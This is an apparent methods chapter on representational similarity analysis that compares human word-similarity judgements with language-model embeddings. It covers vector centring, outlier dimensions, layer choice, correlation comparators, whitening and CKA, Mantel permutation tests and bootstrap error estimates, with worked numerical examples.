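Before centring, "cup" and "lion" are the closest pair because both lie near the mean and so point almost exactly along the shared direction. After centring, "cup" and "mug" are the closest pair, followed by the two animals. Centring does not change Euclidean distance, which puts "cup" nearer to "lion" (2.2) than to "mug" (4.1).

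Centring has to happen before the cosines are computed. Rescaling the finished matrix to run from 0 to 1 can't replace it because, as *Shared Emotion Geometry* points out, a linear rescaling can't change either Pearson's or Spearman's correlation. If the mean is taken over a list that contains only animals, centring also removes whatever animals have in common. Taking the mean over a large, varied vocabulary avoids this.

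The way anisotropy arises gives some support for centring. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that researchers first thought the vectors in a model's vocabulary table occupied a narrow cone, then found that they were spread almost evenly around a centre that had moved away from the origin. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) attribute this shift to Adam, the standard algorithm for training language models. If they are right, the shared direction comes more from the training method than from what the words mean.

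Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues measured the effect of centring on eight current models in *From Associations to Activations* (2026), using 5,000 nouns. They predicted the cosines between each model's internal word vectors from other measures of word similarity, including the model's own answers in word tasks. Centring raised the average share of variance explained from 0.50 to 0.59. None of these measures came from people, so the gain in an RSA score against human judgements could be larger or smaller.

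### A few very large dimensions

In transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models, a few dimensions can cause much of the crowding. Timkey and van Schijndel showed this by measuring how much each dimension adds to the sum in the cosine formula.

In the last layer of XLNet, a 2019 model, one of the 768 dimensions has an average value of 180. The others average about −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, while the squares of the other 767 values add up to about 460. So two word vectors that both have 180 in the large dimension will have a cosine of about 0.99, even if their other values are unrelated.

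The large dimensions also vary a lot from word to word, so they determine which pairs look close. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest one and recomputed the cosines, the new values explained 3% of the variance in the old ones for XLNet's last layer and 5% for BERT's second-to-last, compared with about 99% for word2vec and GloVe. An RSA score for the affected layers would depend mostly on a single number per word, and these dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to whether a word came first in the text.

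One correction is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. When Timkey and van Schijndel tested this against four sets of human word-pair ratings, including SimLex-999, agreement with the ratings improved in every layer of all four models except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most cases but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because it leaves each dimension's spread unchanged. Replacing each vector's entries with their ranks also helped, though often less.

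Stronger corrections can do harm. Whitening rotates and stretches the space until every direction has equal variance. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that full whitening made every tested model worse, while removing the mean direction gave a small, reliable gain in models with a large mean vector. These were models of whole sentences, but whitening probably made them worse by amplifying directions that contain little except noise, which applies to word vectors too.

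The effect of a correction depends on the model and on the text around the word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no higher than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024), standardising LLaMA2's vectors barely changed the ranking of cosines for phrases in natural English sentences (the values before and after correlated at 0.96), but changed it considerably for phrases in neutral sentences (0.65).

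It is less clear that the large dimensions are useless to the model. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing them hardly affected the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. But Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found between 4 and 38 such dimensions, out of several thousand, in the last layer of each of eight newer models. Setting them to zero cut one Qwen model's accuracy at predicting the next word from 49.9% to 32.2%, though two of the eight models lost almost nothing. In most of the models, these dimensions favour common words such as "the" as predictions. They are therefore a poor guide to what "cup" means, so there is still a case for reducing their influence. But the corrected matrix then describes an adjusted space, in which dimensions the model relies on count for much less.

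### One vector per word from a contextual model

#### Which layer

Schiekiera and colleagues studied eight models with 28 to 42 layers, each of which produces its own vector for a word. Each model also has a table of fixed vectors that serves as its input. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared this input table with the later layers in over 40 models. They grouped 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", by their vectors and scored how well the groups matched human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The input vectors averaged about 0.45, and the best later layer about 0.55. Much of the information about categories is therefore available before the model has processed any context.

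The last layer is usually a poor choice. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) used regression to predict 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and pleasantness, from the vectors of ten models. The final layer was not the best for any property in any model. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) also finds that anisotropy rises sharply in the last layers. However, Timkey and van Schijndel found that once they standardised the vectors, the later layers of their older models matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones. Some of the apparent loss of meaning in late layers may therefore come from using uncorrected cosines.

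Trying every layer and reporting the one that best matches the human data inflates the score, because the same data are used to choose the layer and to test it. *Shared Emotion Geometry*, which compares models with one another, avoids this by using the layer of each model where the vectors are furthest apart on average. That layer was between 25% and 58% of the way through the network.

#### Bare word or sentence

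The simplest input is the word by itself. The word is then first in the text, unless the model adds a special start marker, and models produce unusual vectors for the first position. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine between two words in that position is above 0.99. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports extreme values at the start of the text, from the early layers through the middle ones.

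Researchers can instead put the word in a fixed prompt, such as "What is the meaning of the word cup?", or average its vectors over many real sentences:

$$e(w)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}h(w,c_i)$$

where *h*(*w*, *c<sub>i</sub>*) is the vector for word *w* in sentence *c<sub>i</sub>*. Averaging mixes a word's senses in proportion to their use in the sample. The average for "mouse" might lie between the animal and the computer device, although people who see "mouse" in a list of animals will think only of the animal.

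Two studies from 2026 had opposite results on whether averaging a word's vectors over 50 sentences works better than using a prompt. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that giving the model some context improved prediction for every property, and that averaging did better than the prompt. Schiekiera and colleagues used the same prompt and number of sentences, but averaging gave lower RSA scores. Against FastText, a static model, the mean score was 0.15 with averaging and 0.21 with prompts. Against the models' own choices of related words, it was 0.35 with averaging and 0.43 to 0.46 with prompts.

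The difference may come from how the two studies measured success. A regression can pick out the dimensions that predict concreteness and ignore the rest. RSA with cosine uses every dimension without reweighting, so traces of topics and unintended senses can lower the scores of the averaged vectors. If this is right, prompts are the safer choice for RSA, but neither study compared the methods on a human dissimilarity matrix.

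The best layer also depends on the input. With prompts, the match to the models' own word choices was best about 30% of the way through the network, but with averaging it was best at about 72%. A layer that worked well in one study may therefore not work well in another that uses a different input.

#### Words split into pieces

Language models process text in units called tokens and split many less common words into several tokens. If a model splits "eggplant" into "egg" and "plant", a researcher can represent the word with the first token's vector, the last token's vector, or the average of the two.

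The first piece is a bad choice in most current large language models because they read from left to right. When such a model computes the vector for "egg", it hasn't yet reached "plant", so "eggplant" and "eggshell" would get identical vectors in the same prompt. The vector for the last piece can draw on the whole word, and *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reviews evidence that models assemble a representation of the whole word at that piece, in the early to middle layers. Averaging the pieces' vectors is still common, though it probably pulls "eggplant" a little towards "egg". Schiekiera and colleagues use averaging, as do Tikhomirova and Wulff.

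The evidence so far suggests that the method of combining tokens matters less than the layer or the input. Shani and colleagues report that their results held up under different methods. For Latin, *LAMB* (2026) cites accuracies of 80.2% with the last token, 79.4% with the first and 77.6% with the average, but the task was to identify grammatical features such as case, which Latin marks at the ends of words. The choice could affect a dissimilarity matrix of word meanings differently, especially if the list has many rare words.

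### Asking the model for ratings

The companies behind models such as GPT-5 and Claude don't release their internal vectors, which is why Shani and colleagues left these models out. A researcher can still ask such a model to rate pairs of words, as they would ask a person. In *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, Ogg and Wolmetz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate every pair from a set of 67 words on a scale from 0 to 100. They repeated the task with 24 combinations of title and surname, such as "Dr. Kim", to simulate different participants, and averaged the answers. The resulting matrices correlated with people's relatedness ratings at 0.46 for GPT-3.5 and 0.70 for GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the method works with any model that can answer questions.

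A matrix built from a model's ratings measures its answers, which can differ from its word vectors. When a model rates "cup" and "coffee", it processes both words together with the instructions, so it can give different ratings for similarity and relatedness, whereas a matrix of cosines has only one value for the pair. The ratings may also draw on training data about how people rate words, possibly including published lists of ratings. Training a model to follow instructions may also change how it uses a 0-to-100 scale without much changing the distances between its word vectors.

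Schiekiera and colleagues compared answers and vectors within the same models and found only partial agreement, with a mean correlation of 0.43 when the models chose among listed words and 0.18 for free association. GPT-4's score of 0.70 therefore can't be treated as describing a semantic space in the way a score for GloVe's cosines does. Ratings are the better evidence about whether a model can judge words as people do, but studying the geometry of its vectors requires access to them.

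## Correlating the two matrices and what this assumes

The researcher has to choose a comparator to turn the two matrices into a single RSA score. Comparators differ in how they define agreement. Some require the model's values to be proportional to the human ones, some allow any straight-line relation, and some use only the order of the pairs.

### Proportional, linear or only in the same order

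In this invented example, people rate the similarity of pairs drawn from four words on a scale that goes up to 10, and two models provide cosines for the same pairs.

| Pair | Human similarity | Cosine in model A | Cosine in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 9 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| car, bus | 8 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| cat, car | 4 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| cat, bus | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| dog, car | 3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
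| dog, bus | 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Both models rank the two pairs of the same kind above the four pairs that mix an animal with a vehicle. Within each group, model A exactly reverses the human order. For example, people find "cat" and "dog" closer than "car" and "bus", but model A ranks "car" and "bus" as closer. Model B ranks all six pairs in the human order, but its cosines drop much more steeply.

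The simplest comparator is the cosine between the two lists of dissimilarities, computed as it is for word vectors. It reaches 1 only if the lists are proportional, so a dissimilarity of zero has to mean the same thing in both systems. If human dissimilarity is 10 minus the rating and model dissimilarity is 1 minus the cosine, both models score 0.97. This is less impressive than it sounds because all the dissimilarities are positive, so even a model that put every word equally far from every other would score 0.88.

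Pearson's correlation subtracts each list's average first. If *h<sub>k</sub>* and *m<sub>k</sub>* are the human and model dissimilarities in cell *k*, out of *N* cells, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum_k (h_k-\bar h)(m_k-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (h_k-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (m_k-\bar m)^2}}$$

It assumes a linear relation but lets the line start anywhere, so adding a constant to every cell makes no difference. It also gives the same result for similarities as for dissimilarities. For model A, the average rating is 4.5 and the average cosine is 0.367. The products of the deviations add up to 4.3, and the squared deviations to 53.5 and 0.458:

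$$r=\frac{4.3}{\sqrt{53.5\times0.458}}=0.87$$

The 4.3 is the sum of 4.6 from the gap between same-kind and mixed pairs and −0.3 from the reversed orders. Model B also scores 0.87, because its cosines follow a steep curve rather than a straight line.

Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank and computes Pearson's correlation on the ranks. It assumes only a monotone relation, in which one value rises whenever the other does. Without ties it simplifies to

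$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where *d<sub>k</sub>* is the difference between the two ranks of cell *k*. From the top of the table down, the human ranks are 6, 5, 4, 1, 3 and 2, and model A's are 5, 6, 1, 4, 2 and 3. The squared differences add up to 22, so the score is 1 − 132/210, or 0.37. Model B scores 1.

Kendall's tau-a also uses only the order. It takes every two cells and checks whether people and the model put them in the same order:

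$$\tau_a=\frac{\text{number in the same order}-\text{number in opposite orders}}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Comparing the six cells two at a time gives 15 comparisons. Model A's ordering matches people's in the 8 comparisons between a same-kind pair and a mixed pair, and differs in the other 7.

| Comparator | Relation needed for a score of 1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Proportional | 0.97 | 0.97 |
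| Pearson | Linear and rising | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Spearman | Same order | 0.37 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau-a | Same order | 0.07 | 1 |

We have little reason to expect a linear relation between cosines and ratings. A rating scale has a lowest point, for instance, so people who have given "cat" and "bus" the lowest rating can't go lower for a pair that seems even less alike, while cosines can keep falling. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations for brain data because a scanner may also distort distances nonlinearly. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* uses Spearman's correlation to compare people's judgements of pictures with their brain activity, on the expectation that the relation is monotone but not necessarily linear.

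Spearman's correlation is also common in recent work on models. *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings* (2026) uses it both to test word vectors on WordSim-353 and to compare the geometries of different sets of vectors. Its advantage over Pearson's correlation is that it can fully capture a curved relationship, provided the relationship is monotonic. Both ignore changes of scale, although *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* gives "scale invariant" as its reason for preferring Spearman's.

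However, ranks discard the size of the gaps. People rate "car" and "bus" four points above the highest-rated mixed pair, but Spearman's correlation treats this gap like the one-point gap between 3 and 4. The 0.87 score is a fairer measure of whether model A separates animals from vehicles. For whether it grades pairs as people do, 0.37 is closer to the truth, though still too high.

Pearson's and Spearman's correlations usually differ less with larger sets of items. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of brain responses to scenes, found almost the same results across brain regions with either measure (the two sets of results correlated at 0.99). In simulations in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021), rank correlations distinguished between models at least as well as plain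 Pearson's did. Spearman's is therefore a sensible default for words. When it differs a lot from Pearson's, plotting one matrix's cells against the other's will show whether the cause is a curved relationship or, as with model A, a wide gap between two groups.

### Tied predictions

Cosines from word vectors are almost never equal, but other models predict many ties. A category model of the four words, for example, gives one value to the two same-kind pairs and another to the four mixed pairs. Researchers often include such a model to test whether word vectors capture anything beyond categories, so the correlation measure shouldn't favour models with ties or models without them.

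Spearman's correlation favours the category model. For comparison, a model C ranks all six pairs as people do, except that it swaps "cat, car" with "dog, bus", so it gets the categories and most of the finer order right.

| Comparator | Category model | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Rho-a | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Spearman's correlation gives tied cells their average rank, so the category model's ranks are 5.5 and 2.5, which are less spread out than the ranks 1 to 6. The formula divides by this spread, so a smaller spread raises the score. Tau-b also divides by a smaller number when there are ties. Tau-a always divides by all 15 comparisons, so the 8 that the category model predicts correctly add to its score and the 7 it leaves tied add nothing.

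Nili and colleagues recommend tau-a whenever some models predict ties. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* follows this advice in a study of how people judge the similarity of objects. According to its title, the networks did no better than category models. Because the study used tau-a, ties are unlikely to explain this result.

Tau-a is slow, however. A matrix for 40 words has 780 cells and so needs 303,810 comparisons, and a significance test may repeat them thousands of times. Schütt and colleagues recommend rho-a instead, a little-used coefficient that Maurice Kendall described in 1948. It is the average Spearman correlation that a model would get if someone broke its ties at random over and over, and it has a direct formula:

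$$\rho_a=\frac{12\sum_k R_k S_k}{N^3-N}-\frac{3(N+1)}{N-1}$$

Here *R<sub>k</sub>* and *S<sub>k</sub>* are the ranks of cell *k* in the two matrices, with tied cells given their average rank. For the category model the products add up to 85.5, which gives a rho-a of 0.69. Without ties, rho-a equals Spearman's correlation.

Human data can contain ties as well. If participants judge each triplet drawn from 40 words once in an odd-one-out task, the 780 cells can take only 39 different values. These ties matter less, because they affect every model in the same way. They keep rho-a below 1 even for a perfect model, but as long as the models predict no ties, rho-a and Spearman's correlation rank the models in the same order.

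### Cells that share a word

All these formulas treat the cells as independent, but each word appears in *n* − 1 of them. "Bus" is in three of the six cells in the example. In a matrix for 40 words, each word is in 39 of the 780 cells.

Suppose that a model reproduces the human distances among 40 words perfectly, except that it puts one word too far from all the others, by three times the standard deviation of the cells. This could happen to a rare word, since the directions of word vectors depend partly on frequency. One misplaced word shifts 5% of the cells, and Pearson's correlation falls from 1 to

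$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.05\times0.95\times3^2}}=0.84$$

An error in the human judgements can affect every entry for a word if it concerns the word itself and not just one pair, as an error in the word's vector can. Entries that share a word are therefore not independent, as the standard significance test for correlations assumes they are. Researchers instead shuffle the word labels of one matrix, which moves each word's row and column together.

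### Whitening and centred kernel alignment

*Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) presents a correction for brain scans. A scan gives a noisy activity pattern for each item, and the researcher computes squared Euclidean distances between the patterns. Noise in the pattern for "cat" affects all three of its distances. The "cat"-"dog" and "cat"-"car" differences share half of their noise, so their correlation is 0.5. After squaring, the correlation between the two distances is 0.25. Distances with no item in common are uncorrelated.

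This result assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution, is equally strong and independent for all items, and swamps any true differences between them. With the pairs in the same order as in the first table, the covariance matrix of the six cells, up to a constant factor, is

$$V=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}4&0&1&1&1&1\\0&4&1&1&1&1\\1&1&4&1&1&0\\1&1&1&4&0&1\\1&1&1&0&4&1\\1&1&0&1&1&4\end{pmatrix}$$

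The whitened Pearson correlation uses the inverse of this matrix to discount variation that noise produces easily:

$$r_w=\frac{(h-\bar h)^{\top}V^{-1}(m-\bar m)}{\sqrt{(h-\bar h)^{\top}V^{-1}(h-\bar h)}\,\sqrt{(m-\bar m)^{\top}V^{-1}(m-\bar m)}}$$

The whitened cosine is the whitened Pearson correlation without the averages subtracted. Both measures whiten the cells of the matrix, whereas whitening word vectors changes the vectors themselves before the distances are computed.

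Any set of dissimilarities can be split into three parts: the average of all the cells, shifts that move one word closer to or further from all the others, and the remaining patterns. Under *V*, the noise variances in any one direction within these parts are in the ratio *n* to *n*/2 to 1. For 40 words the ratio is 40 to 20 to 1, so whitening gives a whole-word shift a twentieth of the weight of the remaining patterns. In the example of the misplaced rare word, the whitened correlation would be about 0.98 even if whole-word shifts made up half the variation in the human matrix, and higher if they made up less.

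Diedrichsen and colleagues report that, in earlier simulations, methods that ignored the dependence chose the correct model 3 to 12% less often than a full likelihood-ratio test. Whitening recovered most of this loss and helped more when there were more items. Schütt and colleagues also found that the whitened comparators distinguished simulated models best.

Whitening raises model A's Pearson correlation from 0.87 to 0.92 and model B's to 0.93, so it doesn't reveal model A's reversed orders. It gives more weight to the division between animals and vehicles, which isn't a whole-word shift because it affects all four words equally.

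The whitened cosine turns out to be a measure that machine-learning researchers already use to compare neural networks, called linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA starts from the vectors. For each system it subtracts the mean vector and computes a matrix *G* of the inner products between all pairs of items, then takes the cosine between the two matrices:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}G^{H}_{ij}G^{M}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(G^{H}_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(G^{M}_{ij})^2}}$$

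Diedrichsen and colleagues prove that centered kernel alignment (CKA) equals the whitened cosine of the squared Euclidean distances if the noise is independent and equal across items. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) gives a version that doesn't refer to noise. CKA is the cosine between the two full distance matrices after each is adjusted so that every row and column averages zero.

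This result also covers the usual word matrices, because 1 minus the cosine is half the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors of length 1. A researcher can therefore compute the whitened cosine between the human and model dissimilarity matrices by centring the rows and columns of both, without having any human vectors. Model A scores 0.96. A model with all words equally far apart would score 0.69, compared with 0.88 under the ordinary cosine.

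Such a high baseline makes raw CKA scores hard to interpret. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two unrelated sets of random vectors with *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> dimensions, which for *n* items is equivalent to

$$\sqrt{\frac{P_1}{P_1+n+1}\times\frac{P_2}{P_2+n+1}}$$

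For two unrelated sets of random vectors, with 300 and 4,096 numbers per word, the expected ordinary CKA score is 0.93 for 40 words and 0.43 for 1,000. Random vectors with many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so any two such sets have nearly the same geometry. When Murphy and colleagues shuffled real brain responses so that they no longer matched the pictures, the ordinary CKA score hardly fell, while a debiased version dropped to about zero. Pearson's correlation, whitened or not, largely avoids this inflation because it subtracts the average cell value.

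### Whether the correction suits human judgements

*V* describes noisy patterns, but a person who rates word pairs doesn't produce a pattern for each word. Misreading the scale while rating "cat" and "dog" doesn't affect the rating of "cat" and "car". When different people rate different pairs, the errors in two cells that share a word may be almost independent, in which case the ordinary Pearson correlation needs no correction.

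Some errors are tied to particular words. A rater who takes "bus" to mean the part of a computer will give odd ratings to every pair containing it. Averaging over many raters shrinks such errors, but doesn't remove them if a whole group shares the same reading. *V* can't represent errors tied to raters, such as when a generous rater raises the ratings of every pair on one list.

In the odd-one-out task, the correlation between cells that share a word has the opposite sign. The cells for "cat, dog" and "cat, car" share only one triplet, "cat, dog, car", and people who keep one pair together in it separate the other. If every triplet gets one independent answer and all three choices are equally likely, the correlation is −1/(2(*n* − 2)), or −0.013 for 40 words, compared with the 0.25 assumed in *V*.

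The correction fits better when a task gives each word a position or a profile. If someone drags "bus" to the wrong part of the screen, all its distances to other words change at once. An error in a word's free-association profile, or in the position a model assigns it to predict people's odd-one-out choices, has the same effect. Even here, *V* is an approximation, because it applies to squared distances and assumes that all words are equally noisy.

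Whitening has a disadvantage when the errors are independent. One word may really be far from all the others, as "justice" would be in a list of animals, and whitening by *V* would give this difference less weight because it looks like probable noise. Diedrichsen and colleagues say that whitening never makes the choice between models worse, but their conclusion depends on how they model the noise and may not hold for ratings.

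A researcher with individual ratings could estimate the dependence from the data. The full covariance matrix for 780 cells has 304,590 distinct entries, too many to estimate from a few dozen people, but the researcher could estimate the average correlation between the errors of cells that share a word and use it in place of the 0.25 in *V*. If that average were 0.02, whole-word shifts among 40 words would be about 1.8 times as noisy as finer patterns, rather than the 20 times implied by 0.25, and whitening would change little. Without such an estimate, the ordinary correlation is the safer main result for ratings and odd-one-out choices, and the whitened correlation can serve as a check on whether a few words are responsible for the score.

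### One score for the whole matrix

Using any of these comparators also assumes that a single number can describe the whole matrix. Model A is an extreme case where it can't. Its Pearson correlation with people is 0.87 over all six pairs, but −1 over both the two same-kind pairs and the four mixed pairs when each group is scored separately. (Two pairs can only give 1 or −1, so the result for the four mixed pairs is stronger evidence.) With more words, a researcher can compute separate scores within and between categories, and *Human Object-Similarity Judgments* does this for several categories of objects.

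A single score also weights every pair equally, however informative it is. If a study uses 40 words, five from each of eight categories, only 80 of the 780 pairs are from the same category. The other 700 are pairs like "cat" and "bus". Suppose that people and a model both rank all 80 same-category pairs above the rest, but the model's order is random within each of these two groups. Its Spearman correlation with the human judgements would average only 0.28, because most of the score depends on ranking pairs of largely unrelated words. People are probably least sure of their judgements about these pairs, too. For this reason, some measures give more weight to pairs of similar words.

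The choice of words can affect the result more than the choice of comparison measure. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compared speech models with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages. Trained models matched this arrangement better than simple acoustic features did, by 0.0545. Choosing different vowels, without changing their number, changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average. RSA, CKA and a third measure, which rotates one space to fit the other, all found a gap in the same direction and of roughly similar size. Word meanings have no independent reference like the acoustic arrangement of vowels, so the effect of choosing different words is harder to detect.

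The cosine between two word vectors also gives the model's dimensions equal weight. If a model has ten dimensions that all reflect an animal's size and one that reflects how dangerous it is, size will dominate the distances, even if people's judgements depend more on danger. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows for linear CKA that rescaling or duplicating features changes how much each one contributes to the score. A low RSA score can therefore mean that a model lacks the information behind people's judgements, or that it has the information but weights it differently. Reweighting the dimensions to fit human data can help tell these apart.

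## Testing an RSA score and finding its upper limit

Suppose 20 people each judge the similarity of all 780 pairs of 40 words, and a model's RSA score with their matrices averages 0.40. The score could be due to chance. A rival model that scores 0.35 could be just as good. And 0.40 could be close to the best possible score, given how much the 20 people disagree. A researcher has to check all three possibilities before concluding much from the score.

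### Why the ordinary p-value is too small

Statistics programs test a correlation *r* over *N* cells by computing

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{N-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and working out how often unrelated data would give a value of *t* that far from zero. With 780 cells, a correlation of about 0.07 already gives *p* < 0.05. With 40 independent observations it would take 0.31. The formula counts every cell as a separate piece of evidence, but the researcher sampled only 40 words.

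The size of the error depends on how much the matrices vary by whole words. Let *a<sub>H</sub>* be the share of the variation in the human matrix that comes from some words being further than others from everything else, and *a<sub>M</sub>* the same share in the model's matrix. If someone shuffles the word labels of one matrix over and over, the Pearson correlations between the two matrices have the variance

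$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\frac{a_H a_M}{n-1}+\frac{2(1-a_H)(1-a_M)}{n(n-3)}$$

With no such shifts in either matrix, the standard deviation for 40 words is 0.037, close to the 0.036 used in the ordinary test. If shifts make up half the variation in both matrices, the standard deviation rises to 0.082, and chance produces a correlation of at least 0.07, positive or negative, about 40% of the time.

### Shuffling the word labels

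A researcher can do the shuffling instead of using the formula for *t*. Biologists call this the Mantel test, after Nathan Mantel, who introduced it in 1967 to look for clusters of cancer cases in space and time.

1. Compute the RSA score with the true labels.
2. Put the word labels of one matrix in a random order, so that each word's row and column move together, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat this *B* times, often 10,000, and count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the true one.

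If there are *b* such scores, then

$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

The two tests can give very different *p*-values for the same correlation. For "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus", Model A's correlation with people is 0.87, and the ordinary test gives *p* of about 0.025. For the permutation test, the researcher can try all 24 orders of the four words. As in the earlier example with "bike" and "lion", 8 of these orders keep the two categories intact. All 8 score at least 0.87, so *p* is 8/24, or 0.33.

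Four words can't give convincing evidence, because even if the correct order scores higher than the other 23, *p* is 1/24, or about 0.04. Nili and colleagues set the minimum at seven items, because six have only 720 orders, though their software requires at least 20 items.

*Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) applies the test to people instead of items. It shuffles the labels of eight participants 10,000 times because the 28 pairs of participants, like pairs of items, aren't independent.

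#### What the test assumes

Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, note that Mantel never stated the null hypothesis. *Approaches to biological species delimitation based on genetic and spatial dissimilarity* (2024) quotes a textbook version of that hypothesis, that the distances in one matrix "are not (linearly or monotonically) related" to those in the other. But shuffling the labels also assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the labels would be equally likely if the two matrices were unrelated.

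Guillot and Rousset simulated what happens when this is false. They placed 50 sites on a map and gave each site two unrelated measurements that each varied smoothly from place to place. At the highest level of smoothness, tests that should have given 5% false positives gave between 25% and 40%. With 200 sites, the rate reached 55%. Nearby sites had similar values on both measurements, so the two sets of distances tended to agree. Shuffling broke up the smoothness, which made the range of chance scores too narrow.

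Word lists can also contain clusters of related words. Suppose a list has five words from each of eight categories, and a model records only the formality of the texts each word appears in. Fruits will have similar values, and so will legal terms. Words that people find similar will therefore tend to be close in the model, and the Mantel test will probably give a significant result. The two matrices do agree on these words, but this is poor evidence that the model represents their meaning.

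Adding the category structure as a third matrix and testing the partial correlation may not solve the problem. Guillot and Rousset found that this approach also failed for smooth measurements, with 27.5% false positives in a simulation that used real elevations from 196 sites in Cameroon. For words, shuffling labels only within each category is safer. Every shuffled matrix then keeps the broad divisions, so a low *p* means that the model also captures some of the finer distinctions.

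The Mantel test can also miss real relationships. *Adaptive Mantel Test for Association Testing in Imaging Genetics Data* (2017) describes its power as extremely low when the items have even a modest number of features. Word vectors have hundreds or thousands, so a non-significant result doesn't show that a model lacks the information.

Passing the test means little. Schütt and colleagues note that RSA scores tend to be positive even for very different systems, because nearly identical items tend to be close together in all of them. They recommend comparing each model with other models and with the noise ceiling.

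### Resampling people, words or both

For those comparisons, a researcher needs to know how much a score would change if someone repeated the experiment. The bootstrap imitates a repeat by randomly sampling the existing data with replacement.

To resample people, the researcher draws 20 from the original 20, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the score again. The standard deviation of the scores over many such draws is the standard error. Resampling words works the same way, except that the researcher has to leave out the cells that compare a word with its own copy. A draw of 40 words from 40 contains only about 25 different ones, and about 20 of its 780 cells are of this kind. These cells are zero for people and for every model, so including them would make the scores too high.

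| Resampled | What the standard error covers |
|---|---|
| People | New people judging the same words |
| Words | The same people judging new words |
| Both | New people judging new words |

Resampling only people is enough if the words are the whole set of interest, such as the names of the months. Otherwise it can produce many false positives. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that did equally well over 1,000 items, then tested them on a small sample of those items. In any small sample, one model will happen to be slightly ahead, and adding people only measures this chance lead more precisely. With 40 simulated people, tests that ignored the choice of items had a false-positive rate of 60%.

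The obvious way to cover both is to resample people and words together, but this overstates the uncertainty. Schütt and colleagues divide the true variance of a score into three parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{both}}\approx\sigma^2_{\text{people}}+\sigma^2_{\text{words}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

The noise term includes random error and the reactions of particular people to particular words. Resampling people alone gives the people term plus the noise, because each person's score already contains some noise. Resampling words alone gives the words term plus the noise, for the same reason. When the researcher resamples both, the noise enters through the people, through the words and through their new combinations:

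$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}\approx\sigma^2_{\text{people}}+\sigma^2_{\text{words}}+3\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

The solution is to run all three bootstraps and combine them so that the extra noise cancels:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{corrected}}=2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{people}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{words}}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

Suppose the true variances are 0.0004 for people, 0.0016 for words and 0.0005 for noise, a total of 0.0025. The bootstraps give 0.0009 for people, 0.0021 for words and 0.0035 for both. The corrected value is 2 × 0.0030 − 0.0035, or 0.0025, so the standard error is 0.050. The uncorrected one would be 0.059. (With few people or words, each term also needs a small adjustment.)

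The same overcounting affects any experiment in which people judge a set of items. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) takes its confidence intervals directly from 10,000 draws of people and scenes together, so they are probably wider than necessary, which is safer than being too narrow. The study also sensibly keeps the upright and inverted versions of each face together in every draw. A researcher whose word list consists of a few categories could similarly draw whole categories.

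The bootstrap treats the word list as a random sample, but most researchers choose their words by hand, often picking clear, familiar examples. The standard error therefore applies only to other lists chosen in the same way.

### Whether one model beats another

Shuffling labels can't show that one model is better than another. Nili and colleagues explain that shuffling simulates the case where the human matrix is unrelated to the models, whereas the null hypothesis for comparing two models is that both match the human matrix equally well.

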